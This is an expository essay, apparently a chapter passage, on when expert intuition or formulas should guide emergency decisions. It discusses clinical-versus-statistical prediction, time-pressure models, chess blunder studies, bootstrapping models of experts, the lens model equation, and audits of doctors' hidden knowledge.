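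In a review for builders of expert systems, which are programs that store specialists' knowledge, Bolger (1995) suggested that builders might model what experts do well and support or replace them where they are weak. An aid built this way could copy a trauma doctor's judgement of an airway and contradict her estimate of blood loss a moment later.

### Experts and formulas

Meehl's 1954 review had about twenty studies to go on. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, repeated the comparison with far more. They looked at predictions about human health and behaviour, and asked whether a person or a fixed procedure, such as an equation, combined the data more accurately. Kahneman and Klein give the count for the 136 studies:

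| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 63 | 46% |
| No clear difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 | 6% |

On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. The judges' experience did not affect this advantage, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews. Grove and Meehl conclude in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula is almost always equal or superior. This is true, but in nearly half the studies the two were equally accurate, and in those cases a hospital would gain from a formula only if it was cheaper or faster than the clinician.

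The studies are also a limited guide to emergencies. Most came from clinical psychology and medicine and covered outcomes such as job turnover, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric stays, few of which have to be judged in two minutes. Some of the formulas' largest advantages were in diagnosing throat infections and gut disorders. Yet *Two Educational Contexts* (Caulfield, 2011) quotes a 2011 passage in which Kahneman says that diagnosticians work in an environment regular enough for intuition. Diagnosis seems to be another case of fractionated expertise.

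Kahneman and Klein explain the results by validity, and think that people do worst against formulas when it is either very low or very high. When validity is low, all the cues are weak. Statistical analysis is more likely than a person to find them, and a formula then applies them the same way every time. Suppose that the best available cue points to the right answer in 60 cases out of 100. Someone who always follows it will be right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who follows it in three-quarters of cases, and on a hunch does the opposite in the rest, will be right less often:

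(0.75 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.55

If the hunches contain no extra information, every departure from the rule costs accuracy.

When cues have very high validity, people know what to do but their attention lapses. If a cue misleads only once in 1,000 cases, a formula that follows it makes one mistake in 1,000. A person who follows it but slips and does the opposite once in every 100 cases makes about eleven mistakes in 1,000. Kahneman and Klein give automatic trains at airports as an example of a task like this.

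Experts can do as well as a formula when the cues are simple and strong, because people learn such cues for themselves if they get enough quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein note that none of the studies comparing clinicians with formulas found clinicians overlooking a highly valid cue that the formula used. A correcting aid therefore has most to offer where there are many weak cues to combine or where the work is so predictable that people stop paying attention.

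Even there, a formula may be impossible to build. Kahneman and Klein list five conditions:

- The builders are confident that they have included the right variables.
- They have an outcome that they can measure reliably.
- They have a body of similar cases.
- The benefit justifies the cost.
- Changing conditions are unlikely to make the formula obsolete.

Personal loans meet these conditions well. Banks know who failed to repay, and formulas have made lending decisions faster, cheaper and fairer than loan officers did. Hospitals are a harder case. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's own tests but far worse in hospitals.

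Clear feedback helps AI systems as well as people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended tasks. Their subject was AI research, but the same probably applies in emergencies, because a system can't learn to improve if nobody can tell it whether it succeeded. Where feedback is good, both people and AI may become skilled, so good feedback alone doesn't justify leaving a task to people. The choice has to rest on measured accuracy, speed and which cues each can observe.

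### What Kahneman and Klein left open

The two men still differed over how often intuition fails. In an interview with McKinsey, Kahneman said he trusted it less than Klein did when a problem was unique or nearly so. He also advised people to gather the facts before using their intuition, whereas Klein worried that methods for avoiding errors can get in the way of insight. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein wanted pilots to use them before take-off but was less keen on them in confused situations, because it takes expertise to judge whether the conditions on a checklist hold. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in such situations, since a list might at least stop them from being overconfident.

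Klein and Kahneman took the opposite positions on urgent decisions from those one might expect. In the same interview, Klein said that people should never simply trust their gut feelings and should consciously evaluate them. Kahneman replied that under time pressure people have to follow them. He meant that they have no alternative, not that intuition becomes more accurate in a hurry. An aid that calculates instantly provides an alternative, so his argument for following intuition is much weaker when one is available.

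A harder problem for Kahneman and Klein's framework is that nobody can tell in advance how valid an environment is. They admit that Tetlock's result was not obvious when he began, and they inferred that political forecasting was impossible largely because experts kept failing at it. If we call an environment valid because experts do well in it, we can't use its validity to explain their success.

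Designers can partly avoid this circularity by fitting a formula to past cases and testing it on new ones. If it predicts well, the environment must contain at least that much regularity. Poor predictions may mean that the environment is irregular, or only that the records lack the cues that matter. For example, a formula could not have used the "sick eyes" the nurses noticed unless someone had entered them in a chart.

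Rare emergencies may offer reliable cues, but someone who faces one only once in a career gets no feedback before having to act. Exercises and simulators can provide practice, though what they teach is only as good as their designers' understanding of the real event.

### Four emergency tasks

A fire commander judging whether a building is about to collapse has fairly good conditions for intuition. There are probably early signs, and he soon sees whether the building stands or falls. His forecast also has little effect on what happens in the next few minutes, unlike the typhoid doctor's. But any one officer sees few collapses, and unusual buildings may give unfamiliar signs. A formula would need measurements of heat, sound and movement from many buildings in the minutes before they fell, which would be hard to collect. For now, a designer has more reason to build an aid that helps the commander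 notice danger than one that contradicts him when he senses it.

Nurses and formulas can both be good at detecting infection in newborn babies. An intensive care nurse sees many babies, and blood tests later show whether most of her suspicions were right, although early treatment can make the results less clear. The same tests give a formula a measurable outcome to predict, and monitors record large amounts of data on vital signs. Clinicians who had only graphs of those signs often missed sepsis, so software could do better than people at reading them. But a nurse at the cot can also see the baby's colour and muscle tone, which the graphs don't show. A sensible aid would alert her to patterns in the vital signs, but a normal graph would not be a reason to dismiss her worry.

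Mass-casualty triage means sorting many injured people by urgency when there are too few staff to treat them all at once. A trauma doctor knows from daily work which injuries kill quickly, but she has seldom had to decide who should wait, and she may never hear what became of the people she sorted. If she puts a man last because he seems beyond saving, he may die because he waited, and his death will seem to prove her right. A formula fitted to records of past disasters would have the same problem, because waiting may have caused some of the recorded deaths. A formula fitted to ordinary trauma patients would avoid this, but it might misjudge people who have to wait, since most of those patients were treated promptly. The doctor's reading of each patient's injuries therefore deserves more trust than her ranking of the patients, and Kahneman's case for a simple checklist is strong here.

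When officers or software identify a radar contact, a confident judgement of its intent deserves much less trust than a reading of its altitude. A computer can measure whether an aircraft is climbing or descending without the slips that busy people make. The Vincennes crew got this wrong, and an aid should have corrected them. Whether the pilot means to attack is much harder to judge. Useful cues can exist, since the commander of USS Sides judged the same flight correctly. But officers meet very few real attacks, so they learn mostly from exercises, and an enemy has good reason to look harmless. Software also has few real cases to learn from, and an enemy who discovers which cues it uses can change tactics.

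## What time pressure does to expert judgement

A trauma doctor who has learned from reliable cues and quick feedback may still make worse judgements when she has to hurry. A decision aid can make up for some of this loss, but only if its designer knows how time pressure impairs her judgement.

### Deciding on less evidence

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with an evidence-accumulation model. In this model, a person choosing between two answers takes in cues one at a time, keeps a running tally, and answers once one side's lead reaches a threshold. Under time pressure she lowers the threshold and answers sooner, but one or two misleading early cues are then more likely to determine her answer.

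In the simplest version, each cue points to the right answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the person answers once one side leads by *k* cues. Her chance of being right, *P*, and the average number of cues she takes in are then:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

average number of cues = *k* × (2*P* − 1) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

Imagine a senior doctor whose cues are right 80 per cent of the time, and a junior whose cues are right only 60 per cent of the time because he doesn't yet know where to look. Both normally decide once one diagnosis is ahead by four cues, but when rushed they decide once it is ahead by two.

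| Doctor | Lead demanded | Correct answers | Average number of cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 4 | 83.5% | 13.4 |
| Junior, hurried | 2 | 69.2% | 3.8 |
| Senior | 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 |
| Senior, hurried | 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 |

When hurried, the junior gets 14 fewer answers right in every 100, and the senior between five and six fewer. But the senior's mistakes become about 15 times as common, while the junior's less than double. Whether experts suffer less from time pressure therefore depends partly on whether we measure the drop in correct answers or the relative increase in mistakes. Real cues overlap, so the pattern here matters more than the exact figures.

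### Fast chess

Chess players make many decisions against the clock, and computers play far better than any human, so researchers can measure how good each move was. According to *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), masters in an early study by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) kept up the quality of their moves with about 5 seconds for each instead of about 120. Class B players, who are much weaker, did not.

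That would fit the idea that masters rely mostly on recognition. But in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet reports an objection from the psychologists Chabris and Hearst. Two grandmasters had scored the moves by their own judgement, and their scores did not distinguish masters from class B players even at normal speed. Such scores could easily miss a decline in the masters' play at faster speeds as well.

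Chabris and Hearst used a strong chess program to compare how often top grandmasters blundered in fast and slow games. The fast games came from six years of the Monaco tournament, where players had less than 30 seconds a move on average. The slow games were between the same players, at about three minutes a move. A move generally counted as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones.

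Chabris and Hearst called the loss of accuracy in fast chess substantial. Gobet replies that the players had about a sixth of the time and made fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves, which is a small loss if they depended mainly on calculating ahead. He admits that nobody can say whether the loss is large or small without figures for weaker players. Counting blunders also misses smaller mistakes, and grandmasters may lose more games through an accumulation of those. Fast games also don't isolate intuition, because players still find time to calculate, as *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues.

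Players may also get used to the pace. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same fast games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves, compared with 5.84 in the tournaments of 2002 to 2007. They think the rate fell mainly because most tournaments had shortened their time limits since 2000, which gave grandmasters more practice at playing quickly. The later players also had higher ratings, which may explain some of the improvement.

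Extra thought helps experts on hard problems. Moxley and colleagues gave chess players five minutes with each position and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. In complex positions, players at every level tended to improve on their first idea. Chassy and colleagues point out that players typically spend a couple of minutes orienting themselves before they propose a move, so even the first idea was probably not a snap judgement.

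### When the position matters more than the clock

The largest study, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016), suggests that the difficulty of a decision matters much more than the time left to make it. It covers only chess positions with six or fewer pieces, which computers have solved completely, so a blunder is a move that throws away a certain win or draw. The data include 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by leading tournament players.

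They measured the danger of a position by the share of legal moves that are blunders, β. A simple formula fits the results quite well:

chance of a blunder = β ÷ (*c* − (*c* − 1)β)

Here *c* is how many times more likely a player is to choose a particular sound move than a particular blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the leading players. When half the available moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6 per cent for amateurs and 1 per cent for leading players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to 38 and 8 per cent, so a leading player in this position errs more often than an amateur in the first.

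Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right half the time. Predictions based on the danger of the position and of those that could follow it were 75 per cent accurate. Predictions based only on the players' ratings were 55 per cent accurate, and those based only on the time left were 53 per cent accurate. Adding either to the information about the position did not improve the prediction. The blunder rate rose sharply only when a player had less than about ten seconds left.

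Time may still matter more in general than this suggests, because the timing data came from games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves, so everyone was already in a hurry. Skill also mattered more when the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, where ratings alone predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy. In a few common positions, though, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

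They also found that extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025), which analysed about 25,000 moves from two common positions in online games with one to fifteen minutes a side. In one position, the move that looks best at first is best, and players did not choose better moves in longer games. In the other, looking ahead reveals a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Weaker players found much better moves there when they had more time, while stronger players already played well in the fastest games.

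The two results are compatible. The senior doctor in the worked example gains fewer correct answers from extra time than the junior, but her mistakes fall by a much larger factor. For a hospital that wants to know how many patients hurried decisions will harm, the number of extra mistakes matters more than the factor.

Faster decisions can also be better ones. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports a 2026 study of professional games by the economist Uwe Sunde and colleagues. Among moves of equal computed difficulty, the faster ones were better on average. The headline gets the cause wrong, since Sunde's explanation is that people think longer when they find a problem harder.

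The accumulation model produces the same pattern, with slower decisions more often wrong, even though longer thought does no harm in the model. Suppose a doctor always waits until one diagnosis leads the other by four cues, and that cues are right 80 per cent of the time in half her cases and 60 per cent of the time in the other half. Her correct answers take 9.7 cues on average and her mistakes 13.2, because most of the mistakes come from the hard cases. She would still make more mistakes if she stopped sooner. Silicon Canals describes a separate 2026 study of 20 grandmasters, in which the same players were more likely to blunder under serious time pressure.

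### Do doctors err because they think fast?

Doctors have a similar dispute about what causes wrong diagnoses. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry and others blame many of them on fast, intuitive thinking, which relies on mental short cuts. For example, a doctor who has just seen a patient with pneumonia may be too quick to diagnose it in the next one. On this view, doctors should slow down and check their first impression. Geoffrey Norman, who studies how doctors reason, and his colleagues think missing knowledge is the more important cause, because a doctor who has never learned to recognise a disease will not find it by thinking for longer.

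Norman's side can cite studies in which faster diagnoses were correct at least as often as slower ones. But the faster doctors in those studies may have been better doctors. To address this, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared each doctor's own diagnoses with one another. They gave eight written cases to 117 residents, qualified doctors still training in internal medicine. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones 129.

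This rules out the idea that quick diagnoses are usually careless, but it has the same weakness as Sunde's result. As Staal and colleagues acknowledge, the residents may have been quick and correct on the cases they found easy. The researchers also tried to mislead the residents by first showing them similar cases with other diagnoses, but this didn't work well enough to test Croskerry's view properly. The few mistakes that matched the misleading cases took 115 seconds, as long as correct diagnoses, while other mistakes took 136. This difference would fit Croskerry's account of bias, but it was not statistically significant.

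Experiments that change how much time doctors have, or think they have, provide better evidence. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes two with different results. ALQahtani and colleagues gave written cases to 42 doctors and made some of them feel they were falling behind. Those doctors answered faster and got fewer diagnoses right. Monteiro and colleagues tested 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors. They encouraged one group to consider each case carefully. They gave the other group less time and asked them to imagine working quickly in an emergency department. Working quickly did not cause the loss of accuracy that ALQahtani and colleagues had found. The emergency physicians were more accurate than the less experienced doctors.

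One possible reason is that doctors who feel they are falling behind are under stress that doctors who agree to work quickly may not feel. The pressure in Monteiro's experiment may also have been too mild to matter. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions, another feature of emergency work, had no detectable effect, although the researchers could recruit only 30 of the 62 residents they approached for the last one.

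Norman's side has the better evidence on whether telling doctors to slow down makes them more accurate. ALQahtani's result shows that time pressure can do harm, but not that bias is the cause. Hurried doctors may also have missed facts in the case or failed to remember what they knew. Doctors could try to slow down only for difficult cases, but they would have to recognise which cases are difficult. In Staal's study, residents who were more confident on average were hardly more accurate than the rest.

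A doctor with two minutes to treat a bleeding patient can't follow the advice to slow down. The dispute over why experts make mistakes matters to her because it affects what a decision aid should offer. The aid should suggest a possibility she hasn't thought of if she lacks knowledge, or give her a reason to reconsider if she knows the right answer but has settled on another.

### Less information, less adjustment and more scatter

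Hurried people may gather less information. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, clinicians answered 16 questions unaided and then again with a medical search tool. Those under high time pressure improved from 31 to 41 per cent correct, and those under low pressure from 36 to 65, so the hurried group gained about a third as much from the tool. The review of clinical reasoning describes 21 general practitioners who called their out-of-hours work "firefighting". They dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information and made sure the patient had a safety net in case the doctors were wrong.

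Doctors do not always gather less information when time is short. In *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, residents used an average of 8.1 cues in real cases where they felt short of time and 7.9 in other cases. But they reported time pressure in only 11 of the 55 cases, too few to rule out a modest effect. Where people do search less, an aid should show them the important facts automatically. In the trauma room, it could display the trend in the patient's blood pressure.

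Hurried people may also adjust less from their first impression. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, cite research in which people under time pressure stopped adjusting from an anchor sooner. In the accumulation model, a mistaken first impression that counts as much as one cue lowers the junior doctor's accuracy from 84 to 73 per cent if he waits for a lead of four, and from 69 to 42 per cent, worse than a coin toss, if he settles for a lead of two. More information on the screen won't help him much, because he will stop reading before he changes his mind. He needs to see the strongest evidence against that impression first.

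A lower threshold also makes judgements less consistent, because chance has more influence when a few cues decide the answer. If the junior judged the same case twice from fresh sets of cues, his two answers would differ 28 per cent of the time with a lead of four and 43 per cent with a lead of two. Researchers call this unwanted variation "noise".

The chess evidence on noise is mixed. Kuperwajs and colleagues found that stronger players agreed more on a move when they had more time, but only in the position where looking ahead helped. Across all players, extra time made no difference to how much they agreed. The study measured disagreement between players, not whether one player would choose differently on another day. Noise pushes judgements in no particular direction, so a warning about one common mistake won't remove it. An aid that always gives the same answer to the same facts could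 reduce it, even if it drew on no more knowledge than the doctor has.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

On familiar problems, time pressure probably causes fewer errors among experts than among novices. The results from Calderwood, Klein and Crandall and from Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest this. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) also describes a study of 34 players in which time pressure worsened the moves of everyone except the best masters. None of these studies is strong on its own, but they are consistent with the two laboratory experiments in *When should I trust my gut?* (2012), where intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew a lot about basketball or designer handbags.

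Raab and colleagues repeated the chess study with 92 weaker players, who had 15 seconds to choose a move and then several minutes to find a better one. The players' first ideas were not clearly better than their later ones, and only 37 per cent of their first choices were also their final ones. The researchers suggest that relying on the first idea works only at higher levels of skill. They tested just four positions, so the skill level at which it begins to work remains uncertain.

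Rehearsed actions seem to hold up well. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-practised checklist steps, although their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. An aid might help such a crew more by recording events and treatments than by prompting steps they already perform reliably. Teams with less practice may still need the prompts, which raised scores considerably in the simulated resuscitations of newborn babies.

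Experts lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar problems. Even strong players judged complex positions less accurately than simple ones when Chassy and colleagues gave them five seconds. The fire chiefs at the burning oil tank had plenty of experience but no pattern to recognise. In the accumulation model, an unfamiliar case might reduce the reliability of the senior doctor's cues from 80 to 60 per cent. If she still decides on a lead of two cues, as she would in any hurry, her accuracy drops from 94 to 69 per cent, the same as the junior's. Returning to a lead of four would raise it to 84 per cent, but she would need to collect about 13 cues in total instead of about four, and she may not have time if the patient is bleeding.

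## Copying an expert's judgements with a model

One way to build an aid that always gives the same answer to the same facts is to fit a formula to an expert's past judgements. The builders need to know what the expert thought of each patient, but not the patient's outcome. That helps in emergency work, where records of outcomes can be missing or misleading. The formula can also be more accurate than the expert.

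### Building the copy

Suppose a hospital wants to copy its senior trauma doctor's estimates of how likely patients are to be bleeding heavily. It collects a few hundred past cases that record the same cues, such as pulse, blood pressure and type of injury, and asks her to score each patient. Linear regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to her scores. When a new patient arrives, staff enter the cues and the formula gives roughly the score she would have given.

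Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this on judgements that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist saw the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the 11 scales of a personality test and rated how psychotic rather than neurotic each patient seemed. Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings. The patients already had diagnoses, so he could check both the psychologists and the formulas against them. The psychologists believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns across the scales, which a weighted sum ought to miss.

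| Who or what made the judgement | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical copy | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Copy of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate copy | 0.43 |
| Simple formula for predicting the diagnosis | 0.44 |

Of the 29 models, 25 outperformed the psychologist whose judgements they copied, and the other four were worse by about 0.01 at most. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent still outperformed their psychologist, so the advantage did not depend on testing them on the same patients.

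The gain was consistent, but copying closed only about a fifth of the gap between the typical psychologist and the simple formula for predicting the diagnosis. A hospital with good outcome records would therefore do better to predict outcomes directly. Goldberg proposed copying only where such records are missing.

Kahneman and Klein think noise is the only plausible explanation for the result. The formula captures how a psychologist usually weighs the scales, without the day-to-day noise. The pooled ratings fit this explanation, because averaging 29 people's ratings cancels most of their individual noise. A formula fitted to the average had little noise left to remove, and it was slightly less accurate than the average itself.

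### The lens model equation

A copy also loses any information that experts use but the formula leaves out. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model makes it possible to compare the gain with the loss. The model treats the environment and the person as two symmetrical sides (Brunswik Society, 2025). The cues between them are linked to the true outcome on one side and to the person's judgement on the other.

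We can split the outcome into a part that the best weighted sum of the cues predicts and a remainder that it doesn't. We can split the expert's judgement the same way, using the weighted sum that best predicts her answers, which is her copy. With every part in standard units:

outcome = *Re* × (best formula) + √(1 − *Re*²) × (remainder)

judgement = *Rs* × (her copy) + √(1 − *Rs*²) × (remainder)

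Regression leaves each remainder uncorrelated with the cues, so neither remainder correlates with either formula. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over many cases then gives the lens model equation:

*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

- *r* is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the true outcomes.
- *Re* is the correlation between the best weighted sum of the cues and the outcomes. It is high when the recorded cues predict well.
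- *Rs* is the correlation between her copy and her actual judgements. Noise lowers it, but so does any use of other cues or of combinations that a weighted sum can't express.
- *G* is the correlation between the best formula and her copy. It is 1 if she gives the cues the right relative weights.
- *C* is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if she tends to be right for reasons that neither formula captures.

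The copy follows its own formula perfectly, so its *Rs* is 1. The second term of the equation is then zero, and the copy's accuracy is *G* · *Re*.

Suppose the trauma doctor weighs the cues well (*G* = 0.9), the cues are quite informative (*Re* = 0.8) and she is fairly inconsistent (*Rs* = 0.7). If *C* is 0, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, while her copy's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Now suppose she also notices the colour of a patient's skin, which nobody enters in the record. If this raises *C* to about 0.5, the equation's second term adds about 0.21, making her about as accurate as her copy. If *C* were even higher, replacing her with the copy would make the judgements less accurate.

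Goldberg's figures show the same trade-off in real data. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *Re* 0.46, *Rs* 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The first term of the equation is therefore 0.24 and the second 0.05. The psychologists knew something that their copies missed, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that knowledge.

### Copies of experts and copies of novices

*Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and models copying them would have averaged 0.64. Kahneman and Klein cite the later published analysis as strong support for Goldberg's finding. It supports the finding for people in general, but the working paper's results for experts are much less favourable to copying.

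| Type of judge or task | Average *C* | Average gain from using the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Field studies | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Researchers supplied the cues | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Judges had to find or assess the cues | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The gain was smaller wherever *C* was larger. An experienced doctor at a bedside resembles the less favourable row in each pair, because she is an expert, works outside a laboratory and has to notice the cues herself. However, only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and the gains were measured on the same cases used to fit the models, which tends to overstate how well a copy performs.

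Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analysed 35 studies and left out any in which the judges received feedback. Replacing judges with models of their own judgements increased accuracy by an average of 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. In 14 medical tasks, the average gain was also zero. For example, the models were more accurate than nuclear medicine doctors at judging the risk of heart disease, but they agreed less with an expert's guideline on when to prescribe antidepressants than general practitioners did.

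The estimated gain depends heavily on statistical corrections. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and in medicine to 0.35. Such corrections estimate the gain with perfect measurements, which a hospital doesn't have, so the uncorrected figures are a better guide to what it would gain in practice.

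A copy that merely equals the senior doctor could still help her juniors, particularly at night when she is away.

### Testing for knowledge that the model lacks

A hospital can test whether its doctors use information that the recorded cues leave out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test, based on doctors' decisions to admit or send home 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. An established risk score for these patients adds up points for eight items, including pulse, blood pressure and two blood tests, one of which is scored differently for men and women.

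The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to come back within 30 days. By this standard, the doctors were right for 55 per cent of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60 per cent. The doctors were very cautious, admitting 86 per cent of patients when only about 42 per cent turned out to need it. They caught 99 per cent of those who did, and the rule would have caught 98 per cent.

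Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors knew anything useful that the score left out. They paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those inputs, then whenever they admitted one patient in a pair and discharged the other, they would admit the right one only by luck. Swapping the two decisions should therefore reduce the number of mistakes as often as it increases it.

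In most of the 1,000 pairs, a swap would have made no difference, for instance because the doctors had admitted both patients. It would have led to more mistakes in 42 pairs and fewer in two. If each of these 44 pairs were a fair coin toss, the chance of a result this lopsided in the doctors' favour would be less than one in ten billion. The doctors clearly knew something that was not in the nine inputs. It might have been whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score.

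No formula that uses only those nine inputs can reproduce that knowledge. A formula with more inputs might, so a positive result gives the builders a reason to look for the missing cues, perhaps with the kind of interviews that drew out the neonatal nurses' "sick eyes". The test is weaker if the doctors' decisions affected the outcomes, as they may have. A patient has to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment there, which could make admissions look wiser than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and because they counted patients who had to come back.

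An expert's extra knowledge does not always make a model's predictions much more accurate. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups, within which simple decision trees could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The doctors' decisions still carried information within the groups. But adding them to the predictions for all 724 test patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

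The researchers then considered rules that left only some groups of patients to the doctors. One rule left them only the group where their judgement added most, and automated the other 86 per cent of decisions. It cut needless admissions from 77 to 54 per cent of the patients who could safely have gone home. But it caught only 97.4 per cent of those who needed admission, below the guideline minimum of 99 per cent. A more cautious rule automatically admitted the patients at highest risk and left everyone else to the doctors. Its results matched the doctors' exactly, because they had admitted all of the highest-risk patients themselves.

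### Weighted sums, short trees and neural networks

Goldberg's weighted sum is the simplest kind of copy to build, since it needs only one weight for each cue. His copies worked fairly well with as few as 86 cases. But a cue's weight stays the same whatever the other cues are. For example, a plain weighted sum can't treat a normal blood pressure as less reassuring in someone who usually has high blood pressure.

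A fast-and-frugal tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions, each of which can lead directly to a decision. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer leads a research programme on such simple rules. Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, describe the rules as easy to understand, apply and explain. They demonstrate the approach in military stability operations, where soldiers at a checkpoint may have only seconds to judge whether an approaching vehicle is a threat.

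An invented tree for a checkpoint might work like this:

1. Does the car match a specific warning from intelligence? If yes, treat it as a threat. If no, go on.
2. Has the driver ignored the signals to slow down? If no, let the car approach. If yes, go on.
3. Is the driver alone? If yes, treat the car as a threat. If no, let it approach.

The tree can be written as a weighted sum. A car gets four points if it matches the warning, two if the driver ignores the signals and one if the driver is alone, and the soldiers treat it as a threat if it has at least three points. The warning outweighs the other two cues together, so when a car matches it, those cues can't change the answer. If the soldiers drop the third question and treat every driver who ignores the signals as a threat, they lower the threshold from three points to two. They will then miss fewer attackers but endanger more families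 who didn't see the signals.

Soldiers can memorise such a tree and use it without a screen, and their commanders can see exactly which action it leads to in each case. Builders can fit it to experts' judgements or to outcomes. People may need particular help with the tasks that suit a tree, where each cue outweighs all the weaker ones together. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's accuracy averaged 0.51 on such tasks, compared with 0.66 when all cues counted equally.

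A neural network has far more adjustable weights than a weighted sum or a short tree, and can learn combinations of cues that they would miss. Training it on records of experts' decisions is a form of imitation learning. It can also learn from raw data such as video of a fire or the sound of a patient's breathing, so it may learn some of the knowledge that *C* measures. But it usually needs many more cases than a weighted sum, and with too few it will fit the experts' random errors as well as their skill. It is also much harder to check than three questions on a card.

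Builders can avoid training a new network by giving a general-purpose language model examples of an expert's decisions. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with three models and 200 pairs of simulated patients competing for one clinic appointment. Kohane measured the models' agreement with one doctor's choices on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the models received 100 of the doctor's other choices, agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for GPT-4o, but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 for Gemini Advanced and from 0.17 to 0.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores varied a good deal between runs, so some of these changes may be chance, and today's models are far more capable. The study still shows that builders have to measure whether examples make a model follow an expert more closely, because they can't assume it.

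### Errors that a copy keeps

Copying an expert's judgements with a model removes random errors but keeps systematic ones. Suppose a doctor overestimates blood loss by 200 millilitres on average, and her errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 300 millilitres. Her typical error, measured as the root of the average squared error, is √(200² + 300²), or about 360 millilitres. A model that perfectly copies her average judgement removes the variation but still overestimates by 200 millilitres.

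Averaging colleagues' judgements doesn't remove a mistake they all make. The average of nine doctors like her would have a scatter of 100 millilitres, but its typical error would still be about 224. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly.

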